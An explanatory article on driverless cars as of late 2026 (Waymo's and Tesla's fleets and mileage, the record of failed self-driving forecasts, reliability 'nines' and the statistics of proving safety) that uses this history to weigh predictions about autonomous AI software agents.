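# Self-driving cars as a test of predictions about rapid AI autonomy

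## What is a driverless car, and where do they run in December 2026?

A driverless car does all the driving itself, with nobody inside who is responsible for taking over. Driverless cars that carry paying passengers are called robotaxis, and they now run in more than a dozen American cities and several Chinese ones. From about 2012, engineers and car executives predicted that driverless cars were a few years away. The cars took much longer to arrive, and when they did, they ran only in mapped parts of selected cities. People now make similar predictions about software agents, which are AI models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment system. The history of driverless cars is long enough, and well enough measured, to test how far such predictions can be trusted.

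### Who has to watch the road

The usual terms for self-driving cars come from SAE International, an engineering association whose standard J3016 sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. The levels describe how duties are divided between the human and the system more than how skilled the system is, though people often read them as a ranking of skill. The most important duty is watching the road. Up to Level 2 a human must watch the whole time, even while the system steers and brakes, and from Level 3 the system watches instead.

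| Level | What the system does | Who must watch the road | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in for a moment | The human | Automatic emergency braking |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | The human | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The human | Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
| 3 | All the driving, in stated conditions | The system, but a human must take over when it asks | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot |
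| 4 | All the driving, in stated conditions, including a safe stop if it cannot go on | The system | A Waymo robotaxi |
| 5 | All the driving, anywhere a person could drive | The system | None in service |

Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (Supervised) to ordinary owners. It can take a car across town, through turns and traffic lights, with the owner's hands in their lap. If it starts to run a red light, the owner is supposed to notice and brake. A Waymo robotaxi can cover the same streets with an empty driver's seat, and if it starts to run a red light, nobody in the car is responsible for stopping it. When nothing goes wrong, the two rides feel much alike to a passenger, but they differ in who has to catch a mistake. The level number doesn't measure how often a system makes mistakes, so a Level 2 system could in principle drive better than one at a higher level.

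People use "self-driving" both for cars that need a human to watch them and for cars that don't. Tesla uses it in the name of a product that needs a watching human, while newspapers use it for Waymo's cars, which need none. Companies developing driverless cars also often put a safety driver in them, a person paid to watch the system and take over if needed. A car is driverless only if it is at Level 4 or 5 and has no safety driver aboard. A Level 2 system is driver assistance, however well it drives.

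The "stated conditions" at Level 4 are called the operational design domain: the roads, speeds, weather and hours for which the makers designed the car. The geofence is the boundary on the map outside which the car will not drive itself. Both can change quickly. In late October 2026, Waymo began adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage in Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the San Francisco Bay Area within a single week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The domain can also shrink. Waymo allowed freeway driving in five of its areas until November, when it paused freeway operations nationwide after an order from California (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

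Driverless cars still need help from people. When a car's software cannot determine what to do, remote staff answer its queries or suggest a path, which is called remote assistance. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 161,824 stops for remote assistance in Waymo's filings with the California regulator for the third quarter of 2026. That is about one for every 200 miles of driving.

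### Waymo's cities, cars and rides

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest driverless service in the United States. The number of cities it serves depends on how they are counted. Waymo gave the figure as 14 at the start of September 2026, when it admitted its first public riders in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, and *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) repeated it. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg list of 14 regions and adds that San José, which the list counts as part of San Francisco, would make 15. That is probably the source of the 15 cities in *Waymo自動駕駛營收成長虧損擴大 Alphabet仍重金投資AI* (蕃新聞, 2026), a Taiwanese news report from the end of October. The lowest figure, 13, which Aguilar Prieto took from the company in mid-November, refers to "operating areas", so Waymo presumably treats two neighbouring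 cities as one area.

Waymo also opens its service in a city in stages. Tens of thousands of people had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa before September, and Waymo gave them access gradually. Anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa has been able to download the app and hail a car only since 14 October, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026).

The best evidence for the size of Waymo's fleet is a safety recall, since a recall has to specify the vehicles it covers. Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November, as Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The cars are spread unevenly across cities. Herger relays a breakdown from the start of September that lists at least 3,800 cars, with more than 1,200 around San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. Denver, San Diego, Tampa and San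 Antonio had dozens each. The service areas also differ widely in size, with 350 square miles in Phoenix and 50 in Dallas. When Waymo adds a city to its map, the service there can therefore be small and cover only part of the city.

Rides are harder to count because Waymo publishes only round numbers, and infrequently. In February, Waymo (2026) reported 15 million rides for 2025, more than three times the previous year's total, and a current rate of over 400,000 a week. FutureSearch, which uses AI to make forecasts, has collected the other weekly figures, which were 250,000 in April 2025, 500,000 in late March 2026 and "over half a million" in mid-November. The published weekly figure therefore doubled in eleven months, then hardly changed over the next eight.

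Exact counts from California's regulator help fill the gap. Hubbard reports 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. That was about 50% more than in September 2025, but only 8% above the previous weekly peak, in April. Rides had dipped to around 288,000 a week in July and August, which Hubbard links to an earlier pause in freeway driving. If Waymo's cars in other states were as busy as those in California, the national total in September would have been a little over 600,000 rides a week. They are probably less busy, since many of those services are new. Herger's estimate is much larger, at 4 million rides a month, but it assigns 1.4 million of them to the Bay Area alone, which is almost as many as the regulator counted in all of California in its record month.

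Miles driven show Waymo's growth most clearly. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The total through September 2025 was 127 million, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025), so Waymo drove more driverless miles in the next nine months than in all the years before. It averaged 3.90 million miles a week from April to June 2026, and FutureSearch puts the rate at 6 million a week by 24 November.

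Waymo calls these miles "rider-only", meaning that no human driver is aboard, but often there is no rider either. In California, the cars were empty for 47.9% of these miles in the third quarter, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Hubbard offers several explanations, including driving to pick-ups, moving between districts and perhaps preparing for new territory, but says the data cannot show which is right. Miles in the state rose 18% that quarter while rides fell 3%, so mileage is an imperfect measure of how many people ride.

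### Tesla on both sides of the line

Tesla is hard to classify because it sells driver assistance and also runs a driverless service. Its robotaxi service began in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with ten or twelve Model Y cars, each with a Tesla employee on board to supervise. Tesla took more than a year to remove those employees from most of the fleet. On 20 August 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) could still report only that the Austin cars appeared to be running on their own.

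Tesla's total of unsupervised miles then rose fast, from 380,000 in late July to more than a million by 3 September, according to James (2026) in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*. By October the company was driving up to 558,000 unsupervised miles in a week. That month Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, responded to a chart showing 438,000 weekly miles for Tesla in Austin and 406,000 for Waymo by saying that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest". As Lambert (2026) pointed out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, the chart compared Tesla's best week ever with Waymo's average for the spring, and Waymo was driving about seven times as many miles nationwide.

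On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari noted in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company had not made clear whether this includes miles with a supervisor in the car. To get from 1 million unsupervised miles on 3 September to 10 million on 2 December, Tesla would have needed an average of 700,000 a week, well above its best week up to late October. A very strong November could explain the total, but it seems likelier that supervised miles make up part of it, in which case the figure is not comparable with Waymo's 271.3 million.

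Tesla's fleet now includes the Cybercab, a two-seat car with no steering wheel or pedals. Tesla unveiled it in October 2024 (Digital Journal, *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'*, 2026), and it entered service in September 2026. At the start of December it was running in Austin and Dallas, and it was due to start in Miami on the 10th. *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (Hale, 2026) reports that 1,107 Cybercabs were on the state's list in late November, but riders had logged only 518. Tesla maintains that list itself, and some registered cars may not be in service. A crowd-sourced tracker cited by Kothari lists slightly more than 1,300 vehicles in the entire robotaxi fleet, including Model Ys.

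### Zoox, China and Europe

Zoox, which Amazon owns, builds a boxy vehicle with seats that face each other and no driver's controls. Zoox opened rides to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025 and in San Francisco that November. The rides were free at first, so strictly speaking the vehicles were driverless cars but not yet robotaxis.

China's largest operator is Apollo Go, a branch of the search company Baidu. It reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides for the third quarter of 2025 and more than 250,000 a week by that October. Waymo had reached the same weekly figure six months earlier, so the two services were then broadly similar in size. Pony.ai had 961 robotaxis in November 2025 and aimed to have more than 3,000 by the end of 2026. WeRide has focused much of its effort on the Gulf, and in autumn 2025 it won a permit to run a driverless commercial service in Abu Dhabi. These figures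 are a year older than the American ones above and probably understate the companies' current size.

In Europe, companies have announced more driverless services than they have started. In February Waymo listed London and Tokyo among more than 20 further cities it was preparing for in 2026. At the end of October 蕃新聞 still described both as cities that a new $5 billion loan would help Waymo reach. Baidu and the American ride-hailing company Lyft announced in August 2025 that they would bring Apollo Go's cars to Germany and Britain.

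### How much of all driving this is

According to the Federal Highway Administration, Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, or about 63 billion a week. Waymo's 6 million weekly miles in late November plus Tesla's mileage in its best week of October comes to about 6.6 million. The two companies' driverless cars therefore drive about one in every ten thousand miles on American roads, and a fair share of those miles are driven without passengers.

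Driverless cars are a common sight in central San Francisco, but fourteen years after the first confident predictions, most Americans still live where they cannot hail one. Their use is growing quickly, though. Waymo's weekly rides doubled between April 2025 and March 2026, and its mileage in California nearly doubled in the year to September. If driverless mileage kept doubling every year, it would take ten years to reach a tenth of American driving. This is not a forecast, but it gives some sense of how long a technology can grow very quickly and remain rare.

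Several things delayed driverless cars: rare situations that the software handled badly, people who supervised it poorly, unsettled liability, regulators, local opposition and the cost of vehicles. Some of these causes are specific to cars. A software agent needs no vehicle or depot, and a bad edit to a spreadsheet is usually easier to reverse than a collision. Others, such as the difficulty of supervising a machine that is nearly always right, have no obvious connection to driving and may also apply to software agents.

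## What was predicted, and what happened?

Most well-known forecasts about driverless cars failed. How badly they failed depends on their exact wording, and newspapers often overstated what the forecasters had said.

### The promises at their source

On 25 September 2012 California's governor went to Google's headquarters to sign a bill allowing tests of driverless cars. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, told the audience they could count on one hand the years until people could experience the cars. The Mountain View Voice (2012) also reported that he expected Google employees to try the cars within a year and the general public to do so "several years after that". Consumer Watchdog's *Jerry Brown Signs Driverless Car Bill* turned his remark about counting the years on one hand into the much bigger claim that the technology would be "widely available" by then.

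Nissan's promise grew in the same way. In August 2013, Nissan (2013) announced that it would have several "commercially-viable Autonomous Drive vehicles" ready by 2020. The company never said the cars would be driverless, though its offer of "true independence and mobility" to old and disabled people could be read that way. The news report *Nissan to have self-driving car on market in 2020* (2013) said the car's computer could be fully in charge. Within a year, Nissan's chief executive, Carlos Ghosn, called self-driving cars "a long way from commercial reality". According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nissan's driverless car?*, he now promised help with traffic jams, lane changes and junctions, with a driver at the wheel.

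In his March 2015 TED talk, *How a driverless car sees the road*, Chris Urmson, who ran Google's project, said the timing was hard to predict. He still implied a target of four and a half years, saying that his elder son could get a driving licence by then and that his team was committed to making sure he didn't. That October, Fortune (2015) reported that he answered a question about when people could buy a self-driving car with a similar remark. Fortune also noted that most car executives expected to wait a decade or more.

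The boldest predictions came over the next two years. In 2021, Gizmodo Australia collected several of them, including a *Business Insider* forecast of 10 million self-driving cars on the road by 2020. John Zimmer, co-founder of the ride-hailing company Lyft, wrote in 2016 that driverless cars would carry most Lyft passengers within five years. He also predicted that private car ownership would "all but end" in big American cities by 2025, according to The Conversation.

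Elon Musk promised self-driving by a specific date more often than anyone else. In January 2016 he thought that within two years a Tesla owner could summon the car from across the country, with the car charging itself on the way. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk's Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* lists this alongside his July 2025 forecast that Tesla would "probably" have autonomous ride-hailing for "probably half the population of the U.S." by the end of that year.

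| Who and when | Claim | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google, September 2012 | People can experience driverless cars | September 2017 | First public service in October 2020 |
| Nissan, August 2013 | Several "Autonomous Drive" models ready | 2020 | Driver assistance only |
| Chris Urmson, Google, March 2015 | His son will not need a licence at 16 | Autumn 2019 | No driverless service open to the public yet |
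| Wang Jin, Baidu, 2015 | Driverless cars on sale in China | 2020 | None on sale; Baidu runs robotaxis instead |
| Ford, August 2016 | A robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals | 2021 | Ford stopped funding its developer, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| John Zimmer, Lyft, September 2016 | Most Lyft rides are driverless | 2021 | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York, charging included | End of 2017 | Apparently done about nine years after the promise, with people doing the charging |
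| Gill Pratt, Toyota, January 2017 | Nobody is close to Level 5 | No date | Still none in service |
| McKinsey, 2017 | Level 4 cars appear, in limited areas | 2022 | Correct |
| General Motors, November 2017 | Robotaxis in large cities | 2019 | San Francisco in 2022; closed in 2024 |
| Rodney Brooks, January 2018 | No robotaxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major US city before 2032 | 2032 | Waymo offered one in San Francisco in 2024 |
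| Elon Musk, Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis | End of 2020 | None by then; about 1,300 by December 2026 |
| Rodney Brooks, May 2019 | No driverless Tesla taxis at all | End of 2020 | Correct |
| Elon Musk, Tesla, July 2025 | Service for half the US population | End of 2025 | Austin, with an employee in each car |

The roboticist Rodney Brooks has kept the longest public scorecard. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) revisited his chart of 20 predictions that car and technology executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none had come true, even late. He chose the predictions and judges them strictly, but zero out of eighteen is still strong evidence that they were too optimistic.

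### The cautious forecasts

Cautious predictions were mostly more accurate. Gill Pratt, head of Toyota's research institute, told a trade show in Las Vegas that the industry was "not even close" to Level 5, according to *How Many American Cities Are Preparing For The Arrival of Self-Driving Cars?* That is still true ten years later. The consultancy McKinsey wrote in 2017 that Level 4 cars would probably appear in geofenced areas within five years, and that proving them safe might take years. Honda promised a Level 3 car by 2020 and missed by about three months, according to Gizmodo Australia.

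Urmson grew more careful too. In March 2016 he told an audience that the wait might be three years or thirty, and that the answer was "a bit of both" (The Next Web's *Great Techspectations* (2016)). He meant that the cars would reach some places, starting with sunny ones, long before others. By 2019 he expected a few hundred or a few thousand cars within five years, but thought it would take 30 to 50 years for them to be everywhere, according to Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*. The five-year forecast was about right. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise had 100 robotaxis in San Francisco by September 2022, and Waymo had 1,500 cars by May 2025.

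Cautious predictions could also be badly wrong. On 1 January 2018 Brooks predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off before 2032, even within a limited area. Waymo had one in San Francisco in 2024, eight years earlier. Brooks accepts that it "looks and feels like" what he described, but he doesn't mark himself wrong because remote staff sometimes help the cars. The cars still have no driver inside, though, and nobody watches each ride ready to brake, so his prediction looks plainly wrong.

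He made a similar mistake this year. In January he wrote that Tesla was "years away from any realistic deployment" of a taxi without a steering wheel, and that he wouldn't be surprised if it never happened. The Cybercab entered service in September.

Brooks's forecasts about the number of cities have held up much better. He predicted ten cities no earlier than 2025 and fifty no earlier than 2028. This summer, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he declared the fifty-city forecast settled early, because Waymo would have to multiply its number of cities several times over in 2027 to prove him wrong. He is almost certainly right. But "no earlier than" forecasts are forgiving, because they count as correct even if the event never happens. For example, Brooks also predicted that a freeway lane reserved for driverless cars would come no earlier than 2021, and that forecast counts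 as correct although no such lane exists.

### How late were the cars?

The answer is different for a first driverless ride, a public service in one city and a car that can drive anywhere.

In October 2015, a blind man named Steve Mahan rode alone in a Google car on ordinary streets in Austin, Texas. This first ride came three years after Brin's forecast and two years before his deadline. By this measure, Google's forecasts would have looked sound at the end of 2015.

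A public service took longer. Waymo opened rides with nobody in the driver's seat to the public in October 2020, in the suburbs of Phoenix. Brin had predicted five years, and it took eight, or 1.6 times as long. General Motors gave itself 25 months in November 2017 but took about 55, or 2.2 times as long, to start charging for driverless rides in San Francisco. The service was still limited. Brooks took three Cruise rides in one evening in May 2022 and found that the cars worked on good-weather nights from about 10:30pm to 5am, away from the most crowded parts of the city. Tesla was the slowest of the three companies. Musk promised robotaxis for 2020, but Tesla didn't take its employees out of most of the Austin cars until 2026.

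How late Urmson's forecast was depends on which city is used to judge it. The deadline he tied to his son fell in autumn 2019. Waymo opened in Phoenix a year after that, but it did not cover the whole stretch from San Francisco to San José, which includes Google's headquarters, until November 2025, six years after the deadline.

No car can yet drive itself anywhere, so nobody can calculate how late the predictions of one will turn out to be. Musk's coast-to-coast drive was due at the end of 2017, and the ability to summon a car from across the country was due in January 2018. Almost nine years later, no company claims to have a Level 5 car, meaning one that can drive itself in every situation. Steven Shladover, who has studied automated driving at the University of California, Berkeley for decades, wrote in 2016 that such a car would not arrive until about 2075.

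A statement such as "driverless cars came ten years late" therefore means little until someone specifies the event. Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that new ideas and their deployment move at very different speeds, and that forecasters go wrong when they confuse one speed with another. The dates above fit this argument well. Google took about six years to get from its first tests to a ride with no driver. Expanding the service has taken eleven more years and is far from finished.

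### Why were the forecasts wrong?

One explanation is that engineers extrapolated from what they had seen the cars do. Google's figures made a short timetable look reasonable. In 2012 Brin said the fleet had gone about 50,000 miles without a safety-critical intervention by the human driver. Popular Science's *Google’s Self-Driving Cars* gave a figure of 36,000 miles between mistakes serious enough to need the driver to step in. Urmson told his TED audience that human drivers make a mistake that leads to a crash about once every 100,000 miles. By these figures, the software seemed to need only a two- or threefold improvement.

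The comparison is unreliable, however. A mistake that requires the driver to step in is not the same as a crash, and Google's drivers had taken over in some of the hard places, such as construction zones, where Brin said the software handed back control. The good figure therefore came from easier miles than a driverless car would have to cover. The faultless early ride in a Google car that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has described is limited as evidence for the same reason. None of these forecasters published the reasoning behind their dates, so the evidence that they extrapolated is good but circumstantial. Brin, at least, knew there was a gap, because he also said that 50,000 miles was "not good enough".

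The most common explanation for these forecasts is money. By 2021, according to an estimate in The Conversation, investors had put more than $100 billion into self-driving companies, and a company that promised cars in ten years would have struggled to compete with one that promised them in three. Musk made his million-robotaxi forecast at an event for investors. Tesla was also selling customers software in advance, at one point for $15,000, and Brooks thinks many of them bought it because they expected their cars to earn money as taxis. *What “Self-Driving” Cars Will Really Look Like*, Shladover's 2016 article in Scientific American, argues that companies gain by overstating how much of the driving their products do, that journalists prefer the most exciting forecast, and that each encourages the other.

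All of this establishes a motive for optimistic forecasts, but it's hard to tell from the outside whether that motive affected the dates people predicted. Some forecasts don't fit that explanation well. Most car executives in 2015 expected to wait a decade or more, although they also had shares to sell. Urmson gave his most cautious forecast, 30 to 50 years, in the same week that his start-up, Aurora, announced new investment from Hyundai. Incentives probably explain which forecasts became famous better than what engineers believed.

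Vague definitions are the best documented of the three, because anyone can compare the original words with the later reports. Those reports turned Brin's "experience" into "widely available" and Nissan's "Autonomous Drive" into a self-driving car. Google's Anthony Levandowski expected to release the technology within five years but added that the form was "still to be determined" (TechRadar's *Google wants some form of self-driving cars on roads by 2018*), so almost anything Google released would have satisfied his prediction. Sceptics can benefit from vagueness too, as Brooks's marking of his 2032 forecast suggests. But vagueness cannot explain the worst failures, because Zimmer's "majority" of rides and Musk's million cars were clear predictions that were wrong by enormous margins.

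### Do these failures count against forecasts about software agents?

In May 2019, Brooks's *AGI Has Been Delayed* used Urmson's estimate for self-driving cars to argue about the timing of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. Brooks reasoned that AGI must be able to drive, so if self-driving cars are 30 to 50 years away, AGI is at least that far away, and probably much further.

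The logic holds if AGI has to include driving, but it doesn't apply to software agents, which can write code or file expense claims without driving. AI also doesn't gain abilities in the order that people find them difficult. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems, but no car could yet drive itself everywhere.

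In October the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared that survey, published by the research group AI Impacts, with AI's later results in mathematics. His article, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, and found that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. AI researchers were closer but still underestimated the pace. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% a year before that date and 94% by September. Most forecasters expected that by the end of 2026 AI could do tasks that take a skilled person three hours, with an 80% success rate, but it reached that level in April.

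Only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and not by much. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they predicted would take six months took six to eighteen months.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives nearly the opposite impression. It tracks the "loudest" public predictions about AI, and by mid-August 2026 only one of the five it had settled had come true. The failures included predictions that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 and that AI would be writing 90% of code by that year. Part of the disagreement arises because loud forecasts are the most likely to be extreme. The rest comes from how forecasts are graded. The ledger counts a forecast that comes true ten months late as a miss, while Todd would call it a little optimistic.

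A reference class is a set of past cases that forecasters use to judge a new one. It is useful for a first estimate, particularly when the people making a prediction have a stake in it and the listener knows little else. But every case belongs to many classes. A forecast about software agents belongs with technology executives' promises of autonomy, which have a terrible record, and also with forecasts of AI progress in the mid-2020s, where the usual error has been to expect too little. We cannot tell from the record which class is the right one. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* takes the sceptics' parallels with past technology bubbles seriously, but warns that sceptics may underrate what is distinctive about AI now.

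The eighteen failed predictions that Brooks lists are closer to one observation than to eighteen as evidence about a different technology. They all concern one technology in one period, and the executives who made them were listening to each other. If driving turned out harder than they all assumed, that alone would make all eighteen predictions wrong.

It is more useful to sort forecasts by what they predict. Most of Todd's items concern what AI can do in a test, while Zimmer's and Musk's concerned how many people would rely on a product. A prediction that agents will finish day-long programming tasks belongs in the first group, and a prediction that they will run most companies' accounts unsupervised belongs in the second. Todd's results give some support to this division, since he and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

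Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Waymo, after seventeen years of work, was earning about $350 million a year in January, according to Brooks. People are buying AI much faster than they ever bought driverless rides. But customers also pay for tools they have to supervise, as Tesla's owners do, so revenue does not measure how much work people let AI do unsupervised.

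The two records agree better than they first appear to, at least for specific promises made by the people building the system. Todd's rule multiplies a company's timetable by one to three. Waymo's first public service took 1.6 times as long as Brin had predicted and 1.2 times as long as Urmson had, and Cruise took 2.2 times as long as General Motors had predicted. Even tripling the timetable would not make the promises of a car that could drive anywhere correct.

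## Why did a perfect demonstration not mean the product was near?

In about 2014 a friend who worked on Google's self-driving project got Andrej Karpathy a ride around Palo Alto, and the car drove perfectly. Karpathy thought the product was very close. He later led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, and he learned from it to distrust demonstrations. "I'm very unimpressed by demos," he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He pointed out that a truck from Carnegie Mellon University was already driving itself on roads in 1986.

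A short ride is weak evidence because even a fairly bad car will usually complete it. A car that has one serious failure every 10,000 miles, a rate invented for this example, has a 99.85% chance (0.9999^15) of completing a 15-mile ride without one. A visitor would need hundreds of rides to see a serious failure. But a fleet using the same software and driving 4 million miles a week, roughly Waymo's mileage in the spring of 2026, would have 400 of them a week. Even a car that failed every 22 miles on average would complete a 15-mile ride without a failure about half the time.

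### The march of nines

Karpathy calls the path from demonstration to product a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three. In his experience, each nine takes about as much work as the one before. The table applies these success rates to 15-mile rides and the same imaginary fleet.

| Rides with no serious failure | Miles per failure | Failures a week in a fleet driving 4 million miles |
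|---|---|---|
| 90% | 140 | 28,000 |
| 99% | 1,500 | 2,700 |
| 99.9% | 15,000 | 270 |
| 99.99% | 150,000 | 27 |
| 99.999% | 1.5 million | 3 |

If 99% of trips went without a failure, a commuter could ride to and from work for a month and probably see nothing wrong, but a company running hundreds of thousands of trips a week would have thousands of failures. For comparison, Waymo's cars are now in an injury crash, regardless of fault, about once every 1.5 million miles.

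Karpathy thinks his team at Tesla added two or three nines of reliability in five years. At that pace, going from 90% to 99.999% would take seven to ten years. About that much time passed between his 2014 ride and the first good measurements of Waymo's crash rate, in 2023, but the match doesn't prove much because he was estimating from memory and nobody knows how often the 2014 car failed.

Each extra nine of reliability is probably hard to achieve because engineers have fewer failures to learn from as the cars improve. A test fleet of 100 cars that each drive 100 miles a day will run into a once-in-1,500-miles failure six or seven times a day, but a once-in-1.5-million-miles failure only about twice a year.

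### Why fixing failures leaves so many behind

Once engineers have fixed the common failures, most of the remaining failures come from the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together common enough to determine how reliable a car is. Examples include a construction zone with an odd layout and a power cut that turns off a city's traffic lights.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, has argued that if this tail is heavy enough, finding and fixing failures one at a time will not make a car safe. Two more invented cars show why. Both meet a situation they can't handle once every 10,000 miles, so a million miles of testing produces about 100 failures for each.

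- One car has ten weaknesses, and each causes a failure every 100,000 miles. The test exposes every weakness about ten times. Engineers fix all ten, and the car stops failing.
- The other has 100,000 weaknesses, and each causes a failure once in a billion miles. The test exposes about 100 of them, nearly all different. Engineers fix every one, and the failure rate falls by a tenth of one per cent.

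A simple count of failures would not tell the two cars apart. The warning sign is that the second car's failures hardly ever repeat.

In the example, each fix corrects only one weakness, which is too pessimistic. Software that learns to avoid a fallen ladder may also avoid a fallen mattress. A car can also stop and request help when it can't interpret a situation, as Waymo's cars did more than 160,000 times in California last summer. The rare situation then causes a delay but usually no crash. Koopman's argument is still a good reason not to extrapolate from the early, easy fixes.

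Waymo's trouble with school buses shows this in practice. American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus has stopped with its red lights flashing, because children may be about to cross the road. Waymo's cars sometimes drove past. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025, which for a software fault means updating the whole fleet. *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that more incidents followed and that the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, opened an investigation.

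Stopped school buses are common, and every American learner driver knows the rule for them, but software has to handle them in many different scenes. The bus may be across a median or half hidden behind a truck, or its lights may start to flash just as the car reaches it. Engineers can fix the versions they have recorded and still miss others, which is probably why the incidents continued. The whole fleet also runs much the same software, so a weakness appears in thousands of cars at once, whereas a human driver's bad habit is limited to one person.

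Incidents in which a self-driving car passes a stopped school bus barely show up in crash statistics, because the car usually hits nobody. A fleet can have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers and still break a rule that protects children.

### How many miles would prove that a car is safe?

A perfect ride proves little about safety. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper for the research organisation RAND, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how much driving would be enough to show that self-driving cars are safe. They started from the American death rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. When they wrote, Google's 55 self-driving cars had covered about 1.3 million miles since 2009 and been in 11 crashes.

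Suppose a car causes deaths at a rate of *r* per mile. Its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−*rn*) when *r* is tiny. To conclude with 95% confidence that a car is no deadlier than human drivers, a test has to be long enough that a car exactly as deadly as they are would get through it without a death only 5% of the time:

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = 3.0, and *n* = 3.0 ÷ (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

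Self-driving cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers in the United States. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

The same rule works for any kind of failure. A 15-mile demonstration ride without a serious failure shows, with 95% confidence, only that the car has fewer than 0.2 serious failures per mile (3 divided by 15), or one every five miles.

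Showing that a car is better than human drivers can take far longer, because two similar rates produce similar counts. Suppose a car would cause 20% fewer deaths. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the car about 43. Chance makes a count of 43 vary by six or seven in either direction, so a gap of 11 is only just large enough to be convincing. Even after that many miles, the car would still fail the test half the time by chance. Kalra and Paddock calculated that an 80% chance of passing requires 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the car is only 5% better.

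People often quote the estimate of billions of miles without mentioning that it assumes a small improvement in safety. If a car prevented 80% of deaths, the same approach shows that it would need to drive about 580 million miles for a good chance of proving that it is safer than human drivers. This figure uses exact probabilities because there would be very few deaths to count. Waymo should reach that total in the summer of 2027 if it keeps driving 6 million miles a week.

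Injuries are much easier to study than deaths because they are about 70 times as common. A car would need to drive 3.9 million miles without an injury to show with 95% confidence that it matches the human injury rate, and 161 million miles to have an 80% chance of proving a 20% improvement.

All of these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same. Koopman has objected that this is normally false, since companies keep changing their software and moving into new places. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, accepts his point but defends the calculations, because a company with too few miles to support its claim under ideal conditions certainly has too few under real ones. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* also argues that nobody starts from total ignorance, because developers take many precautions before a car goes on the road, so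 the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies couldn't prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended simulation, other kinds of testing and small public pilots. Waymo expanded roughly this way, going from 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 to 20.9 million there in 2024. This matters when judging the forecasts of the 2010s, because even if Google's car had been good enough in 2014, nobody could have shown it for years.

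### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, which is enough for a serious comparison with human drivers. Waymo estimates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places, or about 183 instead of 1,024. They also had 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death.

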